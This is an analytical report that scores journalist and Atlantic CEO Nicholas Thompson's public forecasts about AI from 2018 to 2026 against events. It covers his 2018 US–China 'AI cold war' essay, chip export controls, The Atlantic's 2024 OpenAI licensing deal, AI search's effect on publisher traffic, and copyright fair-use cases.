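# Nicholas Thompson's public claims about AI, 2018–2026, scored against events

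## Who Nicholas Thompson is and how his claims are scored

Nicholas Thompson is an American journalist and media executive. He became editor-in-chief of the technology magazine Wired in 2017 and chief executive of The Atlantic, a magazine of politics and culture, in 2021. He has commented on artificial intelligence in both jobs, and many of his remarks are claims that can be checked against events. These claims concern rivalry between the United States and China, AI's effects on publishers and jobs, and which companies would lead. The oldest were more than eight years old by December 2026.

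Thompson worked as an editor before taking the executive job. After a first spell at Wired, he moved to The New Yorker. In *Running on AI*, an October 2025 interview, he told Molloy that the magazine's editor, David Remnick, hired him on the understanding that he would only edit, then put him in charge of the iPad app and later the website. He then returned to Wired to run it. According to the introduction to The Gradient Podcast's *Nicholas Thompson*, he also co-founded Atavist, which was sold to Automattic in 2018, and Speakeasy AI, a software platform meant to make online conversations more constructive.

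The Atlantic announced Thompson's appointment in December 2020. He has said that press reports at the time put its losses at $20 million to $30 million a year. In a January 2026 interview with Jeff Berman on the business podcast Masters of Scale, he said the magazine had "maybe 800" thousand subscribers when he arrived and 1.46 million at the time of the interview, and he credited much of the growth to constant testing of the paywall. He knows the subscription business from working in it, but he knows AI research as a reporter and heavy user, so his claims about publishing deserve a little more initial trust than his claims about what models will be able to do.

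Thompson has no say in what The Atlantic prints. He runs the business, and the editor, Jeffrey Goldberg, runs the journalism. Both report to the board. "I have no idea. I have no control," Thompson told Molloy about the day's stories. The separation seems to be real, since the magazine published criticism of his own deal with OpenAI. This report therefore doesn't treat Atlantic articles about AI as evidence of Thompson's judgment, or his videos as statements of the magazine's views.

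### Where he comments on AI

Most of his commentary is in "The Most Interesting Thing in Tech", a near-daily video series on LinkedIn that has lately turned to AI. He stopped for about two weeks when he took the Atlantic job. When he started again, one of the first comments asked why a chief executive was still doing this. He told Berman that he continues because the videos force him to keep learning. He said they also turned out to be good for business, because chief marketing officers, who buy advertising, watch them. He insists that he still makes them as a journalist, without clearing them with his communications staff, and that he sometimes upsets partners.

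The podcast, *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, is newer. It comes from Atlantic Re:think, the part of The Atlantic that makes content with advertisers, and began on 4 December 2024 with Thompson interviewing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton about machine consciousness. By late November 2026 a podcast directory listed 50 episodes, the latest with the Beijing-based investor Kai-Fu Lee on the race between the US and China.

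An interview programme is hard to score because the guest makes most of the predictions. The notes to the Hinton episode mention leading scientists who expect superintelligent AI in five to ten years, but their forecast does not count for or against Thompson. His questions are not scored either, since interviewers often put forward views they do not hold.

The third channel is his appearances on other people's programmes. They are a small part of his output but the most useful of the three channels for checking claims, because he has to answer at length, the host presses him, and somebody usually publishes a transcript.

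### The interests behind the commentary

Thompson comments on an industry that pays his company. In 2024 The Atlantic signed a licensing deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In such deals, an AI company pays to train on a publisher's text or show it in answers. He also sits on the board of ProRata, a startup whose search engine shares revenue with publishers. In the January 2026 interview he called ProRata's way of paying publishers "a really good model" for the whole industry. He may well be right, but he is not a neutral judge because of these ties.

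The first season's links in the podcast's feed lead to a folder labelled with PwC's name in the sponsored section of The Atlantic's website. Two of that season's six episodes had executives from PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, as guests. Dan Priest, its chief AI officer in the US, discussed how companies stay competitive, and Scott Likens and Heather Horn discussed sustainability. According to more recent notes to the Atlantic Re:think series, it is independent of The Atlantic's editorial staff, and any sponsored episode will carry a label with the sponsor's name. The videos also earn money. The notes to *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*, a September 2026 episode of Channels with Peter Kafka, mention "his own sponsored videos and podcasts".

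These interests conflict. The Atlantic's contract with OpenAI gives Thompson a reason to speak well of that company, but AI companies also copied the magazine's archive without asking, which gives him a reason to criticize the industry, and he does so freely. He told Molloy that AI was the best editorial tool journalists had ever had and also a force that "could completely obliterate us". He told Berman that none of the technology companies could be trusted as partners, and in the next sentence that the people who run them are his friends. These interests don't make his forecasts wrong. They are most worth remembering when he talks about his own company's prospects, since a chief executive can hardly be anything but optimistic about those. He said, for example, that The Atlantic was "as well positioned in the AI era as anybody could be".

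In *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*, published by the news site Semafor in October 2026, Tani (2026) reported that the podcast had caused friction at the magazine. Staff complained that Thompson's bookings, intentionally or not, undercut the newsroom's efforts to get the same people. One of his guests was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Four people familiar with the matter said the podcast was a particular source of tension between Thompson and Goldberg, who does not answer to Thompson and is close to the magazine's owner, Laurene Powell Jobs.

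Two days later the media writer Simon Owens defended Thompson. In *The Atlantic’s CEO enters his influencer era*, Owens (2026) called the arrangement "pretty harmless" and wrote, "I just don't see any real conflict here." He pointed out that Thompson has no influence over the newsroom and says at the start of each episode that the podcast is separate from it. He argued that employees everywhere now build personal followings and that the sponsorship money goes straight back into the company. He also thought Thompson had earned some leeway by helping to bring The Atlantic through hard years as chief executive.

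That is a fair answer on newsroom independence, but it only partly answers the staff, who complained about competition for guests. It does not address whether sponsors and partners influence what Thompson says about AI. If the money goes to The Atlantic and not to Thompson, he has less of a personal motive, but he still has a professional one, because raising money for The Atlantic is his job.

### How the scoring works

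The scorer first records his exact words, the date he said them, and any deadline or condition he gave. Some of his claims are conditional forecasts, which say that something will follow if a stated condition holds. These get a score only if the condition came about. The scorer then decides what would count as a hit before looking at what happened. Someone scoring in 2026 already knows about the years since 2018, and in hindsight a vague claim can be made to fit almost any outcome. The test for a hit therefore has to come from the wording of the claim, as a listener at the time would have understood it.

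There are five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | What he said would happen did happen, by the deadline if there was one |
| Partly borne out | One part of the claim came true and another did not, or the direction was right and the size or timing clearly wrong |
| Not borne out | The deadline passed without the event, or events went clearly the other way |
| Not yet due | The deadline falls after December 2026 |
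| Too vague to score | No observation would settle whether he was right |

A claim without a deadline counts as a hit if the event has happened. If the event has not happened, it still might, so the claim counts as a miss only where events have moved clearly against it, and is otherwise too vague to score. This rule favours Thompson, but avoiding that would probably mean inventing deadlines for him.

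A remark about Apple shows how the scoring works. When Bob Safian interviewed Thompson for Masters of Scale, he asked about the group of technology companies worth more than a trillion dollars. Thompson answered: "Apple is definitely going to be there, right? In three years, right?" The conversation refers to Time's Person of the Year shortlist as the previous week's news, which puts it in December 2024, so the deadline is December 2027. He attached no condition. The claim is a hit if Apple's market value is at least a trillion dollars at that date, and the verdict for now is "not yet due".

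The Apple prediction will very probably turn into a hit, but that will be little evidence of foresight. Apple was worth more than $3.5 trillion at the time, so it would have to lose more than two-thirds of its value for Thompson to be wrong. He knew that this was the safe choice, since he contrasted Apple with the AI chipmaker Nvidia, which he said "could be worth much less". Anyone can build a good record from predictions this safe, so each verdict needs a note on how surprising the claim was when he made it, in addition to the count of hits and misses.

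In the same answer, Thompson said that the companies in the group had roughly the same expected value over five years, with Apple having the higher floor and Nvidia the higher ceiling. This claim is sensible but too vague to score. An expected value is an average of possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. Only one outcome will occur, so no share price in 2029 could show that he had the average wrong.

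### Limits of the sample

The largest gap is the videos, which seem to have no complete archive with transcripts. The claims that can be checked therefore come mostly from interviews, and they lean towards what the hosts wanted to ask about, often the media business and the fortunes of large companies. A bold forecast he made in one short video in 2022 could easily be missing. It is impossible to know whether the missing claims are better or worse than those in print.

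Thompson has also said that he picks his video topics because they interest him, not because they matter most. His silence on a subject therefore doesn't show that he thought it unimportant, and it would be unfair to mark him down for developments he never discussed.

Some of the transcripts are machine-generated, and their errors can reverse a meaning. Masters of Scale warns that its transcripts are automatic and not fully corrected. In the 2024 interview, Thompson says that OpenAI's founding idealism has largely gone and that the company will become like every other. The transcript then has him say "I don't think" the period in which OpenAI was different is closing. He must have meant that it is closing, and either he misspoke or the software transcribed him wrongly. A scorer who read only that sentence would attribute to him the opposite of his view. When a verdict depends on the wording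 of a claim, the surrounding sentences have to support the scorer's reading of it.

Thompson and the political scientist Ian Bremmer co-wrote Wired's 2018 essay on a cold war between the US and China over AI, and outsiders can't tell who contributed which forecast. Both men signed all of it, so its hits and misses count as Thompson's too, but they are weaker evidence about his own judgment than something he said alone.

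Hedging is the most common difficulty in scoring Thompson's claims, because he speaks carefully about AI, at least when he has time. In the 2024 interview, he asked whether OpenAI would still have a technical lead over Google in two years and answered, "I don't know." That is not a forecast, so it gets no score, and neither does his statement that Nvidia "could" shrink. A little later, he described a gap of about $500 billion between the AI revenue that companies' spending assumed and what AI was actually earning. He allowed that this might end badly for Nvidia, but said his "hypothesis" was that it would not. He took a side there, if only mildly, so the remark gets a score, with the hedge quoted next to it.

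## The 2018 Wired essay on a US–China AI cold war

In October 2018, Thompson and Bremmer published a long essay in Wired on the rivalry between the United States and China. It contains Thompson's most ambitious forecast about AI, which is also one of his oldest. People now cite the essay as "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All", but its first online headline was "The AI Cold War That Could Doom Us All", as preserved in NextDraft's *AI, AI, Oh…*. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 academic publications on the subject and traced the term "AI cold war" to this essay.

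The story starts in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go while 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked Chinese player, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to build a $150 billion AI industry by 2030. The US government gave AI much less attention. NetLingo (2018), a blog that paraphrased the essay at length, gives the example of Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, who thought AI might threaten jobs in 50 to 100 years.

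Thompson and Bremmer also argued that AI may favour authoritarian rule, and that the US and China would be wrong to wall off their technology sectors from each other. They wrote that a permanent split would "only give techno-authoritarianism more room to grow". Techno-authoritarianism is their term for authoritarian rule strengthened by digital surveillance and AI.

The essay's claim about AlphaGo concerns the past, so it gets no score. It is plausible but slightly oversimplified. Beijing had already named AI as a priority in its 2015 "Internet Plus" plan, before the AlphaGo matches, so AlphaGo probably sped up an effort that had already begun.

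Bremmer made part of the argument before Thompson did. Ten months before the essay, Bremmer and Kupchan (2018) warned in *Risk 3* of a "global tech cold war" in which Africa, India, Brazil and even Europe would have to decide whose products and standards to adopt.

### The imagined 2022

The essay's most checkable passage describes what 2022 would look like if the US and China kept pulling apart, and they did. In 2019 the Trump administration restricted American sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and in October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) records a 2022 order that Chinese state bodies use only computers made in China. The separation was far from complete, and in April 2022 a Carnegie Endowment study still described the US as "deeply technologically enmeshed"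 with China. But the scenario required only continued confrontation, so it gets a score.

In the scenario, the US and its key allies have banned Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. This forecast was right by the deadline. In 2020 Britain ordered its carriers to remove Huawei from their 5G networks. Canada announced a ban on both companies in May 2022, and American regulators stopped approving their new equipment that November. Germany was the main holdout. The forecast was safe, however, because Australia had barred both companies from its 5G networks two months before the essay appeared, and Congress had just restricted federal purchases from them.

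China was also supposed to have reduced its reliance on American chips. At the end of 2022 it had not, at least for AI, where its laboratories still trained their models on Nvidia hardware. But in October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Much of that fall came from governments blocking or discouraging sales rather than from China no longer needing the chips. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries' data centres, so the claim is only partly right even now.

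The essay was half right about common standards. The US and China had no shared rules for what AI may do, and they still have very little beyond joint declarations. But engineers from both countries wrote the 5G standard in the same international body, and both countries sit on the main international committee for technical AI standards. A reader in 2018 would have taken "no common standards" to include technical standards.

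The essay was most clearly wrong about research. Thompson and Bremmer imagined American and Chinese academics increasingly putting their best AI work in "government safes" instead of presenting it at international conferences. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that researchers in the US and China still wrote more AI papers together than researchers in any other pair of countries, although growth in the number of these papers had slowed to about 2% in the latest year. Since then, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In September 2025, the journal Nature published DeepSeek's paper on how it trained its reasoning model R1.

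AI research has become somewhat more secretive. Leading American laboratories stopped publishing details of their best models, but mainly to protect a commercial lead, and the secrets belong to companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the US. That is a small move in the direction the essay predicted, and the open-weight releases far outweigh it.

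The essay was right that France and Russia would be far behind the US and China. France has since produced Mistral, probably Europe's best-known AI company, but the country has not caught up. Few people in 2018 would have predicted otherwise.

The last prediction was that other countries would commit to one side's technology, in arrangements "uncomfortably close to the arms and security pacts that defined the Cold War". Most have avoided doing so. Research cited by He and Heeks found Southeast Asian governments hedging, to different degrees, over Huawei's 5G equipment. They also describe a South Korean plan for "sovereign AI", promoted to countries wary of both powers. Open-weight models make hedging easier, since a company in Jakarta can run a Chinese model on American chips. There are exceptions, such as G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that gave up Chinese equipment and investments to work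 with Microsoft, but the general pattern contradicts the forecast.

*The Algorithms of August* (2018), published in Foreign Policy the month before the essay, predicted many AI arms races instead of a face-off between the US and China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also carried the commentary on its site. It named Canada, France and Singapore as countries that could make great strides. Thompson and Bremmer were closer to the truth about the leading models, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. The commentary was more accurate about other countries, predicting that many governments would go their own way. It also argued that AI would spread widely because it "is software—not hardware", but that reasoning has held up poorly because hardware became the focus of the rivalry.

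### Data, state ties and chips

According to the essay, China's advantages were that it had more data and that its technology companies worked closely with the state. This view was common at the time. Kai-Fu Lee, later a guest on Thompson's podcast, called data the new oil and China the new OPEC (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, *Spirals of Delusion*, 2022).

The two advantages were real for facial recognition, and they worked together because police contracts gave companies both money and footage. But developers trained language models largely on text from the open web, much of it in English, so a billion Chinese phone users were less of an asset than they had seemed. Computing power ran short, and He and Heeks list it among the constraints on Chinese AI, along with a shortage of top talent, inefficient state funding and censorship.

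Close ties to the state also had drawbacks. In November 2020 Beijing halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. It then fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and took action against the ride-hailing company Didi. Alibaba lost more than half its market value in little over a year. It was not protected by its membership in the "AI National Team", the companies Beijing had chosen to lead in particular areas of AI.

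DeepSeek, the Chinese company that most alarmed Washington, was never on that team. A hedge fund in Hangzhou paid for it, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. This doesn't make state support worthless, since Alibaba recovered and now produces some of the most widely used open-weight models. But a reader relying on the essay's two advantages would have predicted neither DeepSeek's success nor China's difficulty with chips. The essay's scenario included chips as a dependence that China would shake off, but they turned out to be the main constraint on China's progress.

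### AI and authoritarian rule

Thompson and his co-author wrote that AI in China "appears to be an incredibly powerful enabler of authoritarian rule". The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested a version of this claim in "AI-tocracy" (2023). They matched almost 3 million Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with more than 9,000 incidents of unrest in news data. Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

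It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they already expect trouble. The economists got around this by using good weather, which brings protesters onto the streets regardless of what the police have bought. Good weather led to less unrest in areas that had invested more in facial recognition, so the technology helped the government keep control. The government's spending also helped the technology improve, as the companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before it.

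This is good evidence for the essay's mechanism, but it covers one technology in one country. Farrell and colleagues made the opposite case about government decisions, arguing that an autocrat's AI learns from data already distorted by fear and censorship, so it can reinforce the ruler's mistakes. Late in 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, despite some of the heaviest surveillance in the world, and the government dropped the policy within weeks. Surveillance helped police find protesters afterwards, but it had not prevented the protests. "Partly borne out" seems fair for China. The essay's suggestion that AI tilts the whole world towards tyranny was phrased as a question.

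Thompson went further when he spoke alone. On Voices in AI's *Episode 77*, recorded soon after the essay came out, he described China's social credit system as something like an American credit score "adjusted for your political beliefs" and for the scores of your friends. He said China was, to some degree, setting up a score like this for every citizen. China has not built a national score of this kind. The system consists mostly of records on companies and blacklists, such as one that stops people who ignore court judgments from buying plane tickets. A few cities tried points schemes, with little effect on most residents. Many Western journalists made the same mistake, but the claim still counts as a miss, and Thompson alone is responsible for it.

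He was more careful about the larger question of how technology and democracy were linked. He told the host that democracy had declined as technology rose, but that he didn't know whether one had caused the other.

### What decoupling cost the United States

The essay warned that decoupling, the separation of the two countries' technology sectors, would deprive American innovation of resources. The worry was reasonable, because Chinese customers help pay for American research and Chinese graduates do much of it.

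Nvidia's accounts are the easiest test. In the financial year that ended in January 2022, before the chip controls, the company's sales to China were $7.1 billion, 26% of its revenue. Three years later they were $17.1 billion but only 13% of revenue, because total revenue had grown from $27 billion to $130 billion. The US government then blocked the main chip Nvidia still sold to China, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion but kept growing. Nvidia would have earned more with an open Chinese market, but demand elsewhere still gave it plenty of money for research.

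The evidence on talent supports the essay more. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked researchers with papers at a leading AI conference, found that 59% of the top fifth worked in the US in 2019 and 42% in 2022. China's share rose from 11% to 28%. Suspicion of Chinese researchers in the US probably contributed, but Chinese universities and companies were also improving quickly, and nobody has cleanly separated the two causes. The field was also growing, so a smaller share does not mean the US was starved of talent.

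The authors also thought that isolation would raise the risk of a surprise breakthrough. That claim is too vague to score, since a risk can rise without anything happening. DeepSeek is not good evidence for it either. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day when R1 became popular in January 2025, but DeepSeek had published a detailed paper on the underlying model a month before. Investors were surprised because they hadn't been reading, and more openness would not have changed that.

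### A "technology embrace" or export controls

In December 2018, Thompson argued on CUNY TV's *Will The Next World War Be Fought In Cyberspace?* (2019) for a "technology embrace" of China to prevent a new cold war. He told Voices in AI that the United States and China should share research and build their technology closer together. He also acknowledged the opposing argument that only a tough line might change the direction of Chinese technology.

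Washington took the tough line, but inconsistently. The controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips and the tools for making them. The Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, then reversed itself after Huang lobbied the president (Phenomenal World, 2025). In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. A guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* called that decision "a disaster". But *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) found that the licensed chips were still not shipping nine months after the decision.

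Chinese companies could not import the best chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. The latest rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), controls such arrangements. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American companies. This puts more pressure on the countries that have been trying not to choose between the United States and China.

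Supporters of controls can point to a large gap in hardware. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing on the H200 decision called that chip six times better than the best one then available to China, and said China had no plans to match it within two years. Liang's complaint about chips also supports their case, because the founder of China's most admired AI company would be unlikely to name the controls as the main obstacle if they had no effect.

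Opponents of the controls answer that DeepSeek succeeded anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips designed to comply with the 2022 rules, which opponents can cite as evidence that the controls failed and supporters as evidence that they were too loose. Huang argues that America does better if China depends on American chips than if it learns to do without them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a different objection, closer to Thompson's. It cites the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that US-associated actors had constructed almost the whole story of a race with China to superintelligence, and adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

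On balance, the controls seem to have slowed China without stopping it. Nobody tried an embrace, so it is impossible to know whether that would have worked better, and the advice gets no score.

Thompson had not changed his mind by January 2025. On Tech Stuff's *The Story* (2025), released five days before R1, he said he thought America's "very aggressive policies" to slow China's AI industry were bad, though most people approved of them. He partly blamed "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI would soon surpass the best human scientists and that the US must keep control of it. Thompson thought Aschenbrenner was "exceptionally bright" and his essay full of insight, but that it was dangerous to go from "whoever controls AI will control the world" to an antagonistic policy towards China.

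The chip controls were already more than a year and a half old when Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, which limits how much it can have caused. Thompson acknowledged this, joking that Aschenbrenner was probably in high school when Trump first went after Huawei. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate large AI models, and Thompson said he did so "in no small part" out of fear that China would get ahead. Newsom's official message gave other reasons, chiefly that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents technology companies using China as an argument against regulation, so Thompson's reading is possible, though it can't be confirmed.

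In 2018, Thompson and Bremmer also allowed that Trump's pressure might end in rapprochement. That claim is too hedged to score, but events in 2026 make it look less far-fetched. Talks in Beijing in May produced no signed agreement. At a summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which explains the wording of the chip rule.

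Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the US Treasury secretary, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Thompson had taken a similar position in 2018, when he said that a decision to kill needs a human, except in missile defence. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug. But the rule on remote chip access came into force the same day, and the pressure has not produced the close cooperation Thompson wanted.

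The table gives the verdicts. Only the first six claims had a date attached.

| Claim | End of 2022 | December 2026 | How surprising in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and key allies ban Huawei and ZTE | Borne out | Borne out | Low: bans had begun |
| China relies less on US chips | Not borne out | Partly borne out | Moderate: already Chinese policy |
| No common standards | Partly borne out | Partly borne out | Moderate |
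| AI research goes into "government safes" | Not borne out | Not borne out | High |
| France and Russia lag far behind | Borne out | Borne out | Low |
| Other countries choose one side's technology | Not borne out | Not borne out | Moderate: Bremmer had raised it in January |
| Data and state ties give China an advantage | – | Partly borne out: in facial recognition | Low: a common view |
| AI is a powerful aid to authoritarian rule in China | – | Partly borne out | Moderate |
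| China is setting up a social credit score for every citizen (Thompson alone) | – | Not borne out | Low: widely reported |
| Decoupling starves US innovation | – | Not borne out | Moderate |
| Decoupling raises the risk of a surprise breakthrough | – | Too vague to score | – |

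## The 2024 OpenAI deal and his forecasts for publishers

On 29 May 2024, The Atlantic and Vox Media each announced a deal with OpenAI. According to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI*, OpenAI could train its models on The Atlantic's archive, which goes back to 1857. It could also use current articles to answer questions in ChatGPT, with a citation and a link. The companies did not disclose the price.

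Thompson described the terms more fully that July in The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*, an interview with Nilay Patel, whose employer, Vox Media, had also signed a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI could train on Atlantic stories for two years. In return, the magazine got money, credits for building tools with OpenAI's models, and a direct line for reporting problems such as bad links. The magazine also let OpenAI include its articles in a search product that OpenAI had promised but not yet launched.

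Patel raised the concern that OpenAI could train on the archive for two years, stop paying, and keep the improved model forever. Thompson answered that OpenAI had to destroy its copy of the data and would need another deal to use it in a later model, such as GPT-6. That clause lets The Atlantic charge again for later models, but it doesn't affect models OpenAI has already trained. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they can't check whether OpenAI complied.

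### Why he signed, and who objected

Thompson wanted money, readers and some influence over how AI products show journalism. OpenAI had already copied the magazine's work without permission, and he thought the useful responses were to sue or make a deal. He told Patel that publishers could not simply bargain together because antitrust law stops rivals from negotiating prices jointly. The most valuable publishers also expect better terms on their own.

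Thompson's own magazine, The Atlantic, published the best-known criticism of the deal on the day it was announced. In *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI*, technology editor Damon Beres compared the deal with Facebook's payments to publishers for live video. BuzzFeed, then worth $1.7 billion, took that money in 2016. Facebook later lost interest, and by 2024 BuzzFeed had lost about 94% of that value. Beres also asked what it meant for a journalism company to be complicit if AI destroyed the internet as people knew it.

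The union objected the next day. In the NewsGuild of New York's *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI* (2024), employees complained that they had learned about the agreement mostly from outside reporting. They asked management to show them the terms and explain why this partnership would go better than earlier ones with technology companies.

Thompson told Beres that publishers had made a mistake with Facebook by depending on it completely, and that The Atlantic would publish the same stories with or without OpenAI. This answers the BuzzFeed comparison well, since The Atlantic relies mainly on subscriptions, but it doesn't answer the complaint about complicity. Thompson shared some of that complaint, and told Patel that finding his own book in the training data of Llama, Meta's model, had seemed like a "violation".

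He then compared AI to a hurricane, saying people should prepare for it instead of getting angry. Patel objected that technology companies are not the weather. Thompson partly agreed, saying that publishers do have some control while the products are new, and that this was a reason to sign early.

The deal's early results were poor. Harrison Dupré's *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI* reported that later in 2024 the staff wrote to Thompson and Goldberg that ChatGPT invented links to partner publications, including The Atlantic, and sent readers to sites that had summarized its reporting. The staff also wanted a say in how AI affected their work. Any influence The Atlantic had gained through the deal had not yet fixed the links. In the January 2026 interview, Masters of Scale's *How to save a magazine*, Thompson said he had faced more anger inside the company over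 this deal than over anything else, but was still "100% confident" that it was right.

### Answer engines and readers

In OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), Thompson forecast that searching with AI models would be "one of the fundamental ways that people navigate the web in the future". This has come true. In July 2025 Google said that its AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, reached more than 2 billion people a month. Digiday, a media and marketing trade publication, reports that OpenAI claims 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, although many of them use it for things other than search. The forecast was a safe one, because Google had launched AI Overviews in the United States two weeks earlier.

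In July he made a slightly riskier forecast, telling Patel that AI search did not work very well yet but would. At the time, people were still laughing at Google's AI for suggesting glue as a pizza ingredient. AI search now works well enough that people use it all the time, but it is still unreliable on news. In October 2025 a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found a significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions.

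By December 2024, he was gloomier about what this would do to publishers. He said in Masters of Scale's *Big Tech trends shaping 2025* that his "default assumption" was that in three years people would navigate the web through answer engines, which write an answer instead of listing links, and would not click out to other sites. This forecast can be scored in December 2027. Because no one could expect clicks to reach zero, a fair test would be whether most searches then produce an AI answer and whether only a small share of those answers lead to a click.

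The half of his assumption about clicking already looks right. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and a link inside the summary in about 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of questions, such as those with simple answers. But only 18% of the searches in Pew's study produced a summary, so the other half of his assumption was still far from true.

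Publishers have lost a lot of traffic since then. *Link economy breaks* (Fischer, 2026) reported Similarweb data showing that US web traffic to about 100 top news sites in the summer of 2026 was roughly 30% below its 2024 peak. Referrals from AI products were growing but were far too small to make up the loss. Thompson had told Patel that in three years The Atlantic would "absolutely not" get as much search traffic from OpenAI, Perplexity and their competitors as it was then getting from Google. That forecast runs until July 2027, and it would take an extraordinary reversal to prove him wrong.

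Thompson said the most valuable thing OpenAI could provide was a search product that sent readers to publishers. That hope has not been fulfilled, at least for the industry. He told Patel that ChatGPT was already sending some readers to The Atlantic, but he gave no number.

### Could The Atlantic live without Google?

An analysis of search traffic gave Thompson a concrete reason to think The Atlantic would survive. After ChatGPT came out, his team took the 100 searches that brought the most people to the magazine's site, plus a random sample of less common ones, and asked which would disappear if a perfect chatbot existed. People searching for the meaning of life would no longer need the magazine's article about it, but those searching for The Atlantic by name would still visit, and they are much more likely to subscribe. The team therefore expected traffic to fall much more steeply than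 subscriptions.

Patel asked what would happen if Google sent no readers. "We're fine, I think," Thompson said, as long as people could still find the subscription page. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that he had told staff to assume that traffic from Google would fall towards zero. Traffic hasn't fallen that far, so the conditional forecast gets no score, but the magazine's growth fits his analysis. It had just over a million subscriptions when it signed with OpenAI, and by September 2026 it had 1.6 million subscribers, according to the notes to Channels with Peter Kafka. In March 2025 the national security adviser accidentally added Goldberg to a group chat about air strikes in Yemen, and the resulting story, which had nothing to do with AI, must also have sold many subscriptions.

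This growth doesn't disprove his December 2024 warning that neither The Atlantic nor any other media company was "fully resilient" if AI kept improving at the same rate, since a company can grow for two years and still be vulnerable. The warning is too vague to score, because almost no company is fully resilient to anything. Fischer's figures give it some support, since direct visits to news sites, which publishers hoped would replace visits from search, had fallen by 25% in three years. Email was one of the few sources of readers that grew, which is better news for Thompson, who has put a lot of work into newsletters.

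### Did the deal help The New York Times?

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying Times articles. Staff at other publishers worried that licensing deals would undercut the case, but Thompson told Patel that The Atlantic's deal "makes it more likely that The Times wins their lawsuit".

His reasoning depends on fair use, the rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, and the fourth is the effect of the copying on the market for the original work. Every deal in which an AI company pays a publisher for training data is evidence that a market exists. If such payments are regular, a publisher can argue that a company that trains without paying has cost it a fee, which it couldn't argue if nobody ever paid.

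The standard objection is that this argument is circular. A copyright owner can always claim to have lost the fee for the use in dispute, so the fourth factor would count against every defendant. American courts avoid this by counting only fees in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. In 1994 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had by then set up a workable system for selling permission.

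Judges split over AI training in 2025. In February Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. He counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against the startup, which appealed. In June two judges in California rejected the licensing argument. In a case against Anthropic, William Alsup held that copyright law did not entitle authors to the market for AI training data. In a case against Meta, Vince Chhabria called the argument circular, but thought authors could often win by showing that AI-written books would flood the market and hurt their sales. The US Copyright Office was closer to Thompson's view. It said in a May report that the fourth factor would weigh against unlicensed use where training licences were available or likely to be.

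In January 2026 Thompson overstated one of the publishing side's successes when he said that Anthropic had to pay authors billions of dollars. The settlement was for $1.5 billion, and it concerned pirated copies of books because Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was fair use.

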